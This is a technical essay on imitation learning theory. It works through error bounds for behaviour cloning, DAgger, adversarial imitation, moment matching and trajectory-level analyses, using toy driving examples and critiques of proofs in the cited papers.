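The table uses ε = 0.001, a learner that makes one mistake in a thousand steps on the road.

| γ | Expert's return | Exact gap | R_max·ε/(1−γ)² | 2R_max·ε/(1−γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The same error rate costs under 1% of the expert's return at γ = 0.9 and half of it at γ = 0.999.

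Both forms of the lemma give a gap of 9.0 at γ = 0.99. On the expert's states, steering straight has an advantage of about 0.09 under the learner's policy, because it avoids a one-in-a-thousand chance of going into the ditch. Multiplying this by the effective horizon of 100 gives 9.0. On the learner's states, the car spends 91% of its discounted time on the road, where it swerves with probability 0.001, and each swerve reduces the return by 99. The product is again 0.09 per step, or 9.0 over the same horizon.

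At γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 the exact gap is close to the bound without the 2, but at γ = 0.999 the gap is half that bound. The linear bound counts a new chance of falling into the ditch at every step, even if the car is already there. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this kind of double counting in a related problem, where an agent evaluates one policy in a slightly wrong model of the environment. They track the probability that the true and modelled processes still overlap, which shrinks by at most a constant factor at each step. When the rewards are correct and transitions are wrong with probability ε, their bound equals the road-and-ditch gap, and their proof that no smaller bound is possible uses the same two states.

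Lobel and Parr also point out that the transition error acts like a change in the discount factor. The learner's return on the road equals that of a perfect driver with discount factor γ(1−ε) instead of γ. At γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001, this product is about 0.998, which cuts the effective horizon from 1,000 to 500.

Their bound carries over to imitation if the learner's error is at most ε in every state. Cloning controls only the average error, which can be low even if the learner errs badly in one important state. Xu and colleagues show this with a process in which only the first decision matters. One action leads to a state with reward +1 forever, and the other to a state with reward −1 forever. The first step accounts for 1−γ of discounted time, so a learner that chooses wrongly with probability p has average error ε = (1−γ)p. Its gap in return is 2γp/(1−γ), which equals 2γε/(1−γ)².

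For ε = 0.001, that gap is 0.18 at γ = 0.9, 19.8 at γ = 0.99 and 1,998 at γ = 0.999. The worst case comes within a factor γ of the bound for these rewards, given in the last column of the table. At γ = 0.999 this learner gets its only important decision wrong every time, yet its average error is one in a thousand. In general, no bound that uses only the average error over the expert's states can grow more slowly than 1/(1−γ)².

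### When the bound becomes vacuous

If rewards span a range of width w, no two returns differ by more than w/(1−γ). The cloning bound is w · ε/(1−γ)², so it improves on this trivial limit only if

ε < 1−γ

The guarantee is useful only if ε times the effective horizon is below 1. With ε = 0.001, that means γ must be below 0.999, or below 0.998 if the theorem includes the unnecessary factor of 2. The learner may still earn part of the expert's return when the bound is vacuous. When ε = 1−γ, for example, the road-and-ditch learner loses γ/(1+γ) of that return, which is just under half when γ is close to 1.

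The condition is harder to meet when ε has to come from data. In the earlier example with a million recorded pairs, cloning guaranteed an average distance just below 0.006, so the bound on the gap is uninformative for γ above about 0.994. If both policies are deterministic, a corollary in the 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues replaces the square root of ln(|Π|/δ)/m, where m is the number of pairs, with the ratio itself. The error is then at most about 0.000017, and the bound stays informative up to γ ≈ 0.99998.

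As γ approaches 1 with ε fixed, the bound always becomes vacuous, but the learner's actual loss depends on the environment. The road-and-ditch learner loses a share γε/(1−γ+γε) of the expert's return, which rises to 91% at γ = 0.9999 and tends to 100%. Kakade and Langford note that discounted shares of time tend to the long-run shares as γ approaches 1, if the long-run shares exist. In the long run, the expert is always on the road and the learner is always in the ditch, however small ε is.

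Now suppose a tow truck returns the car to the road with probability 0.1 at each step in the ditch. With q for this probability, the gap becomes

γε / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γ(ε+q)))

With the tow truck, the gap in return at γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.001 is 9.8 instead of 500, and as γ approaches 1 the share of return lost tends to ε/(ε+q), or about 1%. The cloning bound is 1,000 in both cases. The expert never needs the tow truck, so its recordings are the same with or without it, and the learner can't tell the two environments apart without knowing what happens after a mistake. Foster and colleagues avoid explicit growth with the horizon by measuring the error over whole trajectories.

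### Training with a shorter effective horizon

So far γ has been the discount factor used to evaluate the learner. The learner can train with a smaller one, γ̂. This doesn't affect plain behaviour cloning, whose training objective has no discount factor, but it does affect methods that plan ahead, such as those that match occupancy measures or infer a reward and then optimise it. If these methods plan in an inaccurate model of the environment, their errors accumulate with the length of the plan. A smaller γ̂ in effect shortens the plan, which reduces the accumulated error but ignores more of the future.

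Ahn, Shim and Lee (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon*, study a learner that has a few expert trajectories and a larger set of recordings of worse behaviour. It cannot try anything out, so it has to infer how the environment responds from those recordings. For rewards between 0 and R_max, they bound the absolute value of the gap by

(2R_max / (1−γ̂)) · [ (γ−γ̂)/(1−γ) + γ̂·ε_P/(1−γ̂) + ε_π/(1−γ̂) ]

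The term with γ−γ̂ covers the rewards that the shorter training horizon neglects, and it is zero when γ̂ = γ. The model error ε_P is the sum of two averages of the total variation distance between the true and estimated next-state probabilities, one over the learner's behaviour and one over the expert's. The imitation error ε_π is the distance between the two policies' action probabilities. Unlike the ε of the cloning bound, it is averaged over the states that the learner would visit in the estimated model.

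The paper's main text states the theorem for averages over the normalised occupancy measure, which would make the left side a difference in reward per step. The proof in the appendix uses total discounted reward. The theorem therefore bounds a gap in return, and it is informative only when its bound is smaller than the trivial bound of R_max/(1−γ).

With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the neglected-future term alone is 20 × 9 = 180, which exceeds the trivial limit of 100. The term falls below the limit only if γ̂ > 2γ − 1, or 0.98 in this case. This means the training horizon must be more than half as long as the evaluation horizon.

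The trade-off is also hard to use as a guarantee, because the bound is vacuous whenever a shorter training horizon improves it. Let h₀ be the judging horizon 1/(1−γ), h the training horizon 1/(1−γ̂), and e the combined error γ̂ε_P + ε_π. The bound is 2R_max · (h₀ − h + e·h²). With e held fixed, a training horizon shorter than h₀ lowers the bound only if 2e·h₀ > 1. In that case its minimum is R_max · (2h₀ − 1/(2e)), which is still above the trivial bound R_max · h₀.

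Ahn and colleagues' bound is loose partly because it counts the neglected rewards twice, once for the learner and once for the expert. When rewards are non-negative, it is enough to count the difference between the learner's and the expert's neglected rewards once, so the term becomes R_max · (h₀ − h). For h₀ = 100 and e = 0.01, the corrected bound is smallest at h = 25, or γ̂ = 0.96, where it equals 75 + 12.5 = 87.5. Training at the full horizon gives 200. With the correction, a shorter horizon gives a nontrivial guarantee, though only that the learner loses at most 87.5 out of a possible 100.

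The experiments support the trade-off better than the theorem does. In small, randomly generated environments, Ahn and colleagues gave the learner one expert trajectory and between 5 and 100 trajectories of worse behaviour, and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds. Performance could peak at a discount factor below the one used for evaluation, and large discount factors did better as the amount of data grew. Model error contributed far more to the bound than imitation error did.

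In simulated robots, lowering the discount factor γ made two existing algorithms worse. These algorithms compare the learner's discounted shares of time with recordings that weight every step equally. In a small example by Ahn and colleagues, the expert takes one action 60% of the time, and this mismatch leads the learner to a different percentage unless γ is 0.5. They corrected the mismatch by starting the learner's imagined episodes from states throughout the recordings. With 40 expert and 80 random trajectories in the supplementary data, the corrected algorithm did best with γ below 0.99 on three of four robots, though each robot was tested with only three random seeds. With about ten times as much data, the benefit of a lower γ was not clearly visible.

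### Shorter horizons in inverse reinforcement learning

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to a learner that knows how the environment works but not the reward. The expert is deterministic and optimal for a true reward R₀ and a true discount factor γ₀. From N recorded state-action pairs, the learner infers a reward that explains them under its own discount factor γ̂, and then follows the best policy for that reward and γ̂. The loss is its shortfall under R₀ and γ₀, from whichever starting state makes it largest. According to their main theorem, with probability at least 1−δ this loss is at most

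(2R_max/(1−γ̂)²) · √( ln(|S|·|Π_γ̂|/(2δ)) / (2N) ) + R_max · (γ₀−γ̂)/((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂))

Here |S| is the number of states and Π_γ̂ is the set of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward under γ̂. The square-root term covers errors in the inferred reward and shrinks with more data. The other term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, which more data does not reduce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu argue that a larger γ̂ makes more policies optimal for some reward, so the learner overfits when data are scarce. An intermediate γ̂ should then work best.

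The returns here are unnormalised, so with R_max = 1 and γ₀ = 0.99 the trivial limit is again 100. At γ̂ = 0.9 the planning term is 90, which leaves 10 for errors in the reward before the bound reaches that limit. The whole bound is below the trivial limit only if N exceeds 2/(1−γ̂)² times the logarithm in the formula. A grid of 100 states with four moves in each has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. If the formula counts all of them, the learner needs about 29,000 pairs at 95% confidence to get below the trivial limit, and the bound can never fall below 90 however many more it sees. By comparison, 100 pairs, one from each state, would reveal this deterministic expert's entire policy.

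Under the paper's definition, Π_γ̂ contains every deterministic policy. An allowed reward must have a single best immediate action in every state. For any deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for its own actions and 0 for all others meets this condition and makes the policy optimal under every discount factor. The set Π_γ̂ is therefore the same size for every γ̂. The paper's claim that it contains only one policy at γ̂ = 0 holds for a single fixed reward, not for the whole set of allowed rewards, so the theorem does not establish the overfitting explanation.

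The proof has two further gaps. It first bounds the expert's advantages by R_max/(1−γ₀), but later uses the smaller R_max/(1−γ̂). With the larger value throughout, beating the trivial bound takes 2/(1−γ₀)² times the logarithm, or 2.9 million pairs in the grid example, whatever γ̂ the learner chooses. The proof also applies McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far a function of many samples is likely to stray from its average, as if each sample had only 1/N of the influence stated in the text.

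The experiments don't depend on the proof. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu ran two inverse reinforcement learning algorithms on four kinds of grid task with γ₀ = 0.99, using ten random environments for each kind. The simplest kind was a 10 × 10 grid with four rewarded goals. To choose γ̂, they sampled 20 values below γ₀, used each one to infer a reward from 80% of the recorded pairs, and kept the value whose policy made the fewest errors on the remaining 20%.

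The best γ̂ was below 0.99 in every task and for every amount of data. With little data, the number of errors typically fell as γ̂ rose to an intermediate value, then increased steeply as γ̂ rose further. The best γ̂ was high when data were very scarce, dropped as the amount of data increased, and then rose again. The values of γ̂ chosen on held-out pairs did almost as well as the best available and better than the true γ₀.

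These errors count the states in which the learner's action differs from the expert's, so they measure agreement, not return. Two learners with the same count can have very different gaps in return, as the ditch and the tow truck show. Also, every state in these tasks can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. The results are good evidence that a shorter horizon can help a learner reproduce an expert's actions, but much weaker evidence about the return it would earn where some mistakes are permanent.

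### When the expert's discount factor is unknown

A reward that gives 1 for each of the expert's actions makes the expert optimal under any discount factor, so a learner cannot infer the expert's discount factor γ from its behaviour in a single environment. Suppose an expert takes a reward of 1 now and passes up another reward ten steps later. This choice is consistent with a later reward of 2 and γ = 0.9, since 2 × 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.70, and also with a later reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. A learner that wrongly assumes γ = 0.99 will conclude that the later reward is worth no more than about 1.1. It may then choose badly in a new environment where the later reward arrives sooner.

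A learner that only copies the expert does not face this problem, because the cloning bound holds for any expert policy. If the later reward is 2 and the judge uses γ = 0.99, waiting would have earned 1.81. The expert's impatience therefore adds 0.81 to the expert's own shortfall but does not widen the value gap.

The value gap depends on the judge's discount factor, so the learner has to measure ε with the same discounted weights. Recordings usually give every step equal weight. Suppose an opening decision leads either to a reward of 1 per step forever or to 0 forever, and the learner always gets it wrong. In recordings of 1,000 steps, this error gives ε = 0.001, and the bound at γ = 0.9 is 0.1. But at γ = 0.9 the opening step carries a tenth of the total weight, so the correct ε is 0.1 and the bound is 10, compared with a true gap of 9.

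Recording the error separately for each step avoids the mistake. Let εₜ be the expected total variation distance at step t on the expert's runs, and suppose the recordings last T steps. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the lemma's argument gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ (R_max/(1−γ)) · (ε₀ + γε₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹ε_{T−1} + γᵀ)

The final γᵀ allows for losing every reward after the recordings end. Both γᵀ/(1−γ) and the rest of the right side grow with γ, so if the judge's discount factor is uncertain, using the largest plausible value gives a bound that covers all the smaller ones. With recordings of 1,000 steps, the last term contributes only 0.004 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 it contributes 368 out of 1,000, even if the learner matches the expert perfectly at every recorded step.

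## Measuring errors on the states the learner visits

Suppose the toy car can get out of the ditch by reversing, which puts it back on the road at the next step. The expert never leaves the road, so its recordings contain no example of reversing. A learner that clones them swerves with probability 0.001 at each step on the road and, in the worst case, never reverses out of the ditch. At γ = 0.99 its return is 9.0 below the expert's, the same gap as when the car could not get out.

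This learner's error is 0.001 on the expert's states. It rises to 0.091 on the learner's own states, because the learner spends 9% of its discounted time in the ditch, where it is always wrong. Only the second measurement includes what the learner does after a mistake. But nobody can collect the learner's states in advance, because they depend on the policy it is still training.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, dealt with this by alternating between training and collecting data. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

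1. The expert acts, and the learner fits a policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert says what it would have done in each of those states.
4. The learner adds the new states and answers to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for many rounds, the learner keeps the policy with the lowest error on its own states.

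In the example, an early policy ends up in the ditch, where the expert's answer is "reverse", and later policies can learn to do that. The expert may also take control part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor policy does not fill the data with states a better one would never reach.

The states change whenever the policy does, so the process may not converge. Ross and colleagues treat each round as one step of an online learning problem, in which the loss in round i is the error on the states that the i-th policy visits. A "no-regret" algorithm has an average loss that approaches, over many rounds, that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Refitting to all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The average error of the policies on the states they visit is then at most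 ε_N, the average loss of the best policy in hindsight, plus a term that vanishes as the rounds accumulate. At least one policy must do as well as this average.

The guarantee is useful only if ε_N is small, which requires some policy in the learner's class to agree with the expert on nearly all the states that the successive policies visited. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise notes that DAgger's improved bounds depend on the loss achievable at visited states and do not guarantee performance with finite data. Ross and colleagues do give a finite-sample version, but with a few runs per round, the number of rounds it needs grows with the square of the horizon.

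One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A human supplied the steering, and the learner was a linear function of a small image. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The player trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck and covered a distance of about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

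Measuring errors this way takes up the expert's time, and *Physical AI* notes that labelling every state takes substantial effort. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that constantly switching between the learner's and the expert's actions makes physical systems oscillate, so experts find it hard to give useful corrections. HG-DAgger, a variant, lets the expert decide when to take over. Such methods tend to work well in tests, but long stretches under expert control can move the system far from the states the learner would reach alone. The guarantee then no longer applies, because it requires the error to be measured on the learner's own states.

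### What one mistake costs

The learner-states form of the performance difference lemma converts an error on the learner's states into a gap in return. The recoverability μ is the most return that any single action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

μ = max over s and a of [V^{π_E}(s) − Q^{π_E}(s, a)]

If the expert is deterministic, an action that agrees with the expert's loses nothing and an action that disagrees loses at most μ. With ε now averaged over the learner's states, the average loss per step is at most μ·ε, and dividing by 1−γ gives

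J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ μ · ε / (1−γ)

Ross and colleagues prove the fixed-horizon version, μ·ε·H, by comparing a series of policies, each of which switches to the expert one step later than the previous one.

The bound needs a slightly different constant when the expert is stochastic. Suppose an expert chooses with equal probability between an action worth 10 and an action worth 0. Its average is 5, so μ = 5. A learner that always takes the worse action is at total variation distance ε = ½ from the expert but loses 5 at this decision, which is twice μ·ε. The bound holds again if we replace μ with the largest spread of Q^{π_E} across the actions in any state, which is 10 here.

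In the ditch with an exit, a swerve loses only the next step's reward, so μ = γ = 0.99. A learner whose error is 0.001 on its own states has a gap of at most 0.99 × 0.001/0.01, or 0.099. The bound is tight because a learner that errs with probability 0.001 both on the road and in the ditch has a gap of exactly 0.099. The same formula gives the cloned learner's gap, 0.99 × 0.091/0.01, or 9.0. As γ approaches 1, the learner with an error of 0.001 on its own states loses only about 0.1% of the expert's return, while the cloned learner loses nearly all of it.

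### When mistakes are permanent

Without the exit, a car that swerves loses every later reward, so μ = γ/(1−γ) = 99. No action in the ditch earns any reward, so the gap stays at 9.0 even if the learner matches the expert's answers there perfectly. DAgger doesn't help here because the only remedy is to swerve less often, and the expert's own recordings already show that the car should steer straight.

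If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, μ can be as large as R_max/(1−γ). Substituting this value gives R_max·ε/(1−γ)², the same form as the cloning bound. Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed horizon H. They construct a problem in which the expert cannot recover from a mistake in less than the full horizon, and an error rate of κ in a single state produces a gap proportional to κH². To keep the gap proportional to H, even a learner that can query the expert has to make errors that become rarer as the horizon grows, which may be very hard in practice.

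### Matching occupancies without asking the expert again

A learner can also learn to get back to the road by trial and error. In adversarial occupancy matching, a classifier called the discriminator scores how closely a state-action pair resembles the expert's. The best-known example is generative adversarial imitation learning. The learner runs its policy in the environment, treats the scores as rewards and adjusts the policy to raise them. The discriminator then retrains on the new runs. Pairs from the ditch score badly because the recordings contain none, and the learner learns that reversing leads back to pairs that score well. The expert never has to say what it would do in a ditch, but the learner needs the real environment or an accurate simulator.

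Xu and colleagues (2020) prove that the gap in return is then at most a constant times √ε/(1−γ), where ε is a divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The original method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence when its discriminator is ideal. For that divergence, the constant is 2√2·R_max if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. To derive it, double the bound R_max·TV(d_E, d_π)/(1−γ) to allow for the wider range of rewards, then replace the total variation distance with its upper limit, √(2ε). With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the gap is at most about 2.8. The cloning bound was 283 for a Kullback–Leibler divergence of the same size between action probabilities.

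A small divergence between occupancy measures is harder to achieve than an equally small error rate per step, so these two numbers do not show that adversarial matching is a hundred times better. In the ditch without an exit, a learner that swerves once in a thousand steps is at total variation distance 0.091 from the expert's occupancy measure. To reduce that distance to 0.001, it would have to swerve only about once in 100,000 steps. Adversarial matching removes the second factor of the effective horizon from the bound, but its training objective is harder to meet by about the same factor. Xu and colleagues say that their result does not make adversarial imitation better overall.

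The √ε bound also presupposes that the learner can measure the divergence. With finite data and a limited discriminator, Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ,

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ (‖r‖_D/(1−γ)) · (e_policy + e_sample + e_opt)

The theorem gives a guarantee only if the true reward r is a weighted sum of functions in the discriminator class D, plus a constant, and ‖r‖_D is the smallest total size those weights can have. The term e_policy is the mismatch with the recordings that remains even for the best policy in the learner's class, and e_opt is the extra mismatch from imperfect training. The sampling error e_sample consists of a measure of the discriminator class's complexity and the term 12Δ√(ln(2/δ)/m), where m is the number of state-action pairs and Δ is the largest score a discriminator can give.

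With 10,000 pairs, Δ = 1 and 95% confidence, that last term is 0.23. At γ = 0.99 and ‖r‖_D = 1, it adds 23 to the bound, or 2.3 with a million pairs. A richer discriminator class tends to lower ‖r‖_D but raises the complexity term.

Xu and colleagues tested imitation methods on three simulated robots, with three expert trajectories per robot, and found that cloning fell behind adversarial imitation as γ rose from 0.9 to 0.999. With many demonstrations, cloning became competitive again. The experiments used only three random seeds.

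### Three kinds of moment matching

Swamy and colleagues treat cloning, DAgger and adversarial matching as forms of moment matching, where a moment is the average of some function of states and actions. In each method, the learner tries to match the expert's moments for every function in a class. The methods differ in which functions they compare and on whose states.

- **Reward moments** are averages of possible reward functions. The learner compares its own runs with the expert's, so differences in where the two policies go count directly.
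- **Off-policy Q moments** are averages of functions that could be the learner's own Q^π. The learner compares its actions with the expert's on the expert's recorded states.
- **On-policy Q moments** are averages of functions that could be the expert's Q^{π_E}. The comparison is again between actions, but on states the learner reaches.

The table gives the resulting bounds, omitting constant factors, for rewards between −1 and 1 and a horizon of H steps. The term ε is the learner's error on its matching problem, averaged per step and scaled to a common range.

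| Moments matched | Needs the environment | Needs further expert answers | Bound on the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | yes | no | ε·H | adversarial imitation |
| Off-policy Q | no | no | ε·H² | behaviour cloning |
| On-policy Q | yes | yes | ε·μ·H | DAgger |

ε measures a different mismatch in each row, so reaching the same value can take more effort in one row than in another. The bounds cover every algorithm of a given kind. Swamy and colleagues also give examples in which the gap grows as ε·H for reward moments and ε·H² for off-policy Q moments, so better analysis cannot remove the quadratic growth for methods that use only recordings.

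Reward matching has a bound without μ and needs no further answers, but it requires a harder search. In a tree where each of four actions leads to a new state, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ten-step paths, and a reward-matching learner may have to consider all of them. Matching Q values on given states is like choosing one of four branches at each of ten levels, which gives 40 options in total.

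The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of states. In *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021), a simulated drone learns to fly through a forest from an expert that sometimes passes trees on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger queries the expert on the states the learner visits, but it fits the average of the answers, so the drone flies straight into the first tree. With a version of DAgger in which a discriminator chooses the loss in each round, the drone learns to swerve.

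### When interaction helps

DAgger's smaller dependence on the horizon does not always mean that it needs fewer demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that for any number of episodes n and any horizon H, there is a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate experts and μ = 1 in which every algorithm, even one that can question the expert, has an expected gap of at least a constant times H/n. A form of behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic and the policy class is small and realizable, so no interactive algorithm can improve on this rate for every such class.

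Experiments with language models are consistent with this. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to turn a model into an expert at arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate it. Because the expert and the copy started as the same model, the copy could represent the expert. Fine-tuning the copy on the expert's answers matched the expert's accuracy, and having the expert assess the copy's own answers improved neither accuracy nor training speed. When the demonstrations came from outside the model's own family, fine-tuning fell well short of the expert's accuracy.

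Interaction can help a lot when the expert's policy is hard to learn but mistakes in imitating it are easy to correct. Foster and colleagues describe two-step tasks in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and the second action can make up for any first action. A learner that has only recordings of the expert and must choose a policy from its class has to learn the pattern, which takes a number of trajectories proportional to the pattern's complexity. DAgger can ignore the first step and learn the correction from a few episodes.

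### Representing values instead of policies

Viano and colleagues extend this to what a learner must be able to represent. Cloning and DAgger usually assume that the policy class contains the expert (realizability), so the class must capture even the expert's arbitrary choices. For example, an expert might choose between two equally good routes by the colour of the sky. The policy class must include that habit, even though the expert's value function is the same for both routes. In one family of problems whose observations include irrelevant details, any policy class that contains all the possible experts is exponentially large, but a two-dimensional class of value functions suffices.

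Their algorithm, OVI, assumes only that the expert's value function Q^{π_E} belongs to a known class 𝒬. It learns the policy one step of the episode at a time:

1. The learner runs the policies it has already chosen for the earlier steps and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches.
2. It finds the function in 𝒬 under which the expert's actions look best compared with its own.
3. It shifts probability towards the actions that this function rates highly, and repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.
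4. It averages the resulting policies and moves on to the next step of the episode.

Working in this order keeps the states fixed while the learner improves its actions. It is a version of on-policy Q matching, and the learner-states form of the lemma again bounds the gap. Viano and colleagues prove that the number of expert answers needed for a gap of at most ε grows as

H⁵ · Q_max⁴ · ln A · ln(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴

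up to further logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and Q_max is the largest possible total reward. The size of the policy class does not appear. However, with H = 10, Q_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the powers alone come to a billion. A variant of the algorithm reduces them to 100,000 for expert answers, but the learner still needs about as many runs of its own as before.

Two further theorems show that OVI needs both the value class and the interaction. If the learner knows only the reward function, it may need a number of episodes proportional to the number of states, even when episodes last two steps and it can question the expert. It can tell which states give reward, but not which actions lead to them. If the learner has a class of just two value functions that contains the true one, but only recordings of the expert, it may again need a number of trajectories proportional to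 the number of states. In the second construction, OVI succeeds after the expert answers one question about a state the expert never visits.

A third theorem concerns offline learners that derive their policies directly from candidate value functions, as several existing methods do. In a problem with three states, such a learner can fall short by at least ¼ however many recordings it has. Two actions are equally valuable, so the learner divides its probability between them, although the expert takes only one. The other action leads to a state missing from the recordings, so the learner has no data there to identify the right candidate. Offline learning becomes possible again if the expert is optimal and its recordings cover the states the learner will reach, but Viano and colleagues do not consider such coverage easy to obtain in practice.

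They also tested how small the learner can be. In four standard control tasks, the expert was a neural network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Offline methods had 10 expert trajectories, interactive methods had 10 rounds of questions, and each result was averaged over 50 random seeds. Cloning and DAgger performed well at full size but deteriorated as the learners' networks shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with 2 units per layer. These tests used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, so they support the idea more than the exact theorem.

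In a separate artificial task, OVI's return approached the expert's faster than DAgger's did, but the total variation distance between OVI's trajectories and the expert's did not shrink. A bound based on that distance would have stayed large even as the difference in return shrank. OVI's guarantee depends instead on 𝒬 containing the expert's value function under the true reward, and a learner that never sees rewards cannot directly check this.

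## Bounds on whole trajectories and the number of demonstrations needed

The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning starts from the error at single states. Foster and colleagues start from the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. They ask how likely the learner is to disagree with the expert anywhere in it. For a deterministic expert whose total reward per episode lies between 0 and R, they prove that cloning from n recorded trajectories gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

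J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not include the episode length, H. With R = 1, a million candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, it is 0.14 for episodes of ten steps or ten thousand.

The theorem requires realizability. In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) doubt that this assumption holds for human experts, because people can behave irrationally or react to things missing from the recorded state.

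### Cloning as an estimate of the trajectory distribution

Foster and colleagues call the method log-loss behaviour cloning, because maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions means minimising the sum of −ln π(a | s), the logarithmic loss. The probability that a policy π produces a whole trajectory is

P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

The factors P belong to the environment and are the same for every policy, so the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable also makes the recorded trajectories most probable. Cloning is thus maximum-likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over trajectories, even though the learner does not know the transition probabilities. The n trajectories are independent samples, although the steps within each one depend on one another.

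To measure the error of this estimate, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance. If the expert produces a trajectory with probability p and the learner with probability q, then

D² = Σ (√p − √q)²

where the sum runs over all trajectories. Many textbooks halve the sum. Without the half, D² runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common. If Π is finite and contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1−δ cloning achieves D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. This holds for stochastic experts too.

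Squared Hellinger distance, D², reflects how many samples it takes to tell two distributions apart. Suppose an expert always gives the same answer and a learner gives it 99% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.01 and D² is also about 0.01. If the expert instead gives two answers with probability 0.5 each and the learner gives them with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the total variation distance is again 0.01, but D² is only about 0.0001. Noticing the first difference takes on the order of a hundred samples, and noticing the second takes on the order of ten thousand.

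### From one disagreement to a gap in return

Let the expert act, and at every state it reaches let the learner also draw an action without carrying it out. Call ρ the probability that the two actions differ at least once in the episode. The proof has three steps:

1. The gap in return is at most R·ρ. As in the earlier direct count for deterministic learners, the learner keeps all the reward from runs without a disagreement and can lose at most R on the others.
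2. The value of ρ is the same if the learner acts and the expert only draws actions. A run with full agreement has probability P(s₁) · π_E(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …, and swapping the two policies leaves this product unchanged.
3. If the expert is deterministic, ρ is at most 4D².

The second step avoids the move from the expert's states to the learner's, which loosens the bound. Both policies are in the same states until they first disagree, so we can look for the first disagreement in either policy's states.

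The factor of 4 in the third step is unnecessary. A deterministic expert never produces a trajectory that contains a disagreement, so p = 0 for every such trajectory, and each one contributes (0 − √q)² = q to D². These contributions sum to ρ, so ρ ≤ D². The bound becomes 2R · ln(|Π|/δ)/n, which is 0.034 in the example.

A weaker bound without H follows directly for any expert. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, the gap is at most R times the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions, and therefore at most R·D. This gives R·√(2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n), or 0.18 in the example. The harder part of the theorem is replacing D with D², so that ten times as many demonstrations make the bound ten times smaller instead of about three.

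### Why this does not contradict the quadratic bound

As the episode gets longer, the quadratic bound holds the per-state error ε fixed, while the trajectory bound holds the number of demonstrations fixed. For example, the toy car that swerves into a ditch with probability 0.001 at each step leaves the road in 63% of 1,000-step episodes, so it loses a great deal of return. But if Π also contains the expert's policy, which always steers straight, each demonstration makes the swerving policy about 2.7 times less likely relative to the expert's. After 20 demonstrations it is about 500 million times less likely, so cloning will not choose it.

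The older analysis first shows that n trajectories reduce the per-state error to the order of ln(|Π|/δ)/n, and then that an error of ε can lower the return by as much as RH·ε. Foster and colleagues point out that each step is tight in some problem. Their theorem implies that, for a deterministic expert in Π, the two steps cannot both be tight in the same problem.

For example, suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the expert at one state in 10,000, and episodes last 100 steps. If its errors are spread out, one run in 100 contains a disagreement. The candidate could lose R on 1% of runs, but it has almost no chance of fitting 1,000 recorded runs perfectly. If its errors are bunched together, they fill all 100 steps of one run in 10,000. The candidate then has a 90% chance of fitting all 1,000 recorded runs, but can lose R on only 0.01% of runs.

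The two analyses also agree if we count recorded state-action pairs. The n trajectories contain nH pairs. If these were independent, the per-state error would be on the order of ln(|Π|/δ)/(nH), and multiplying by RH would give R · ln(|Π|/δ)/n. This is the same rate as the trajectory bound, which holds even though the pairs are dependent.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that cloning has a gap of exactly zero after a single demonstration in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth, even though some policy with per-state error ε loses on the order of εH² there.

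### How the horizon can return

The bound can still depend on the horizon H through R. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows in proportion to H, although it stays the same as a fraction of the largest possible return.

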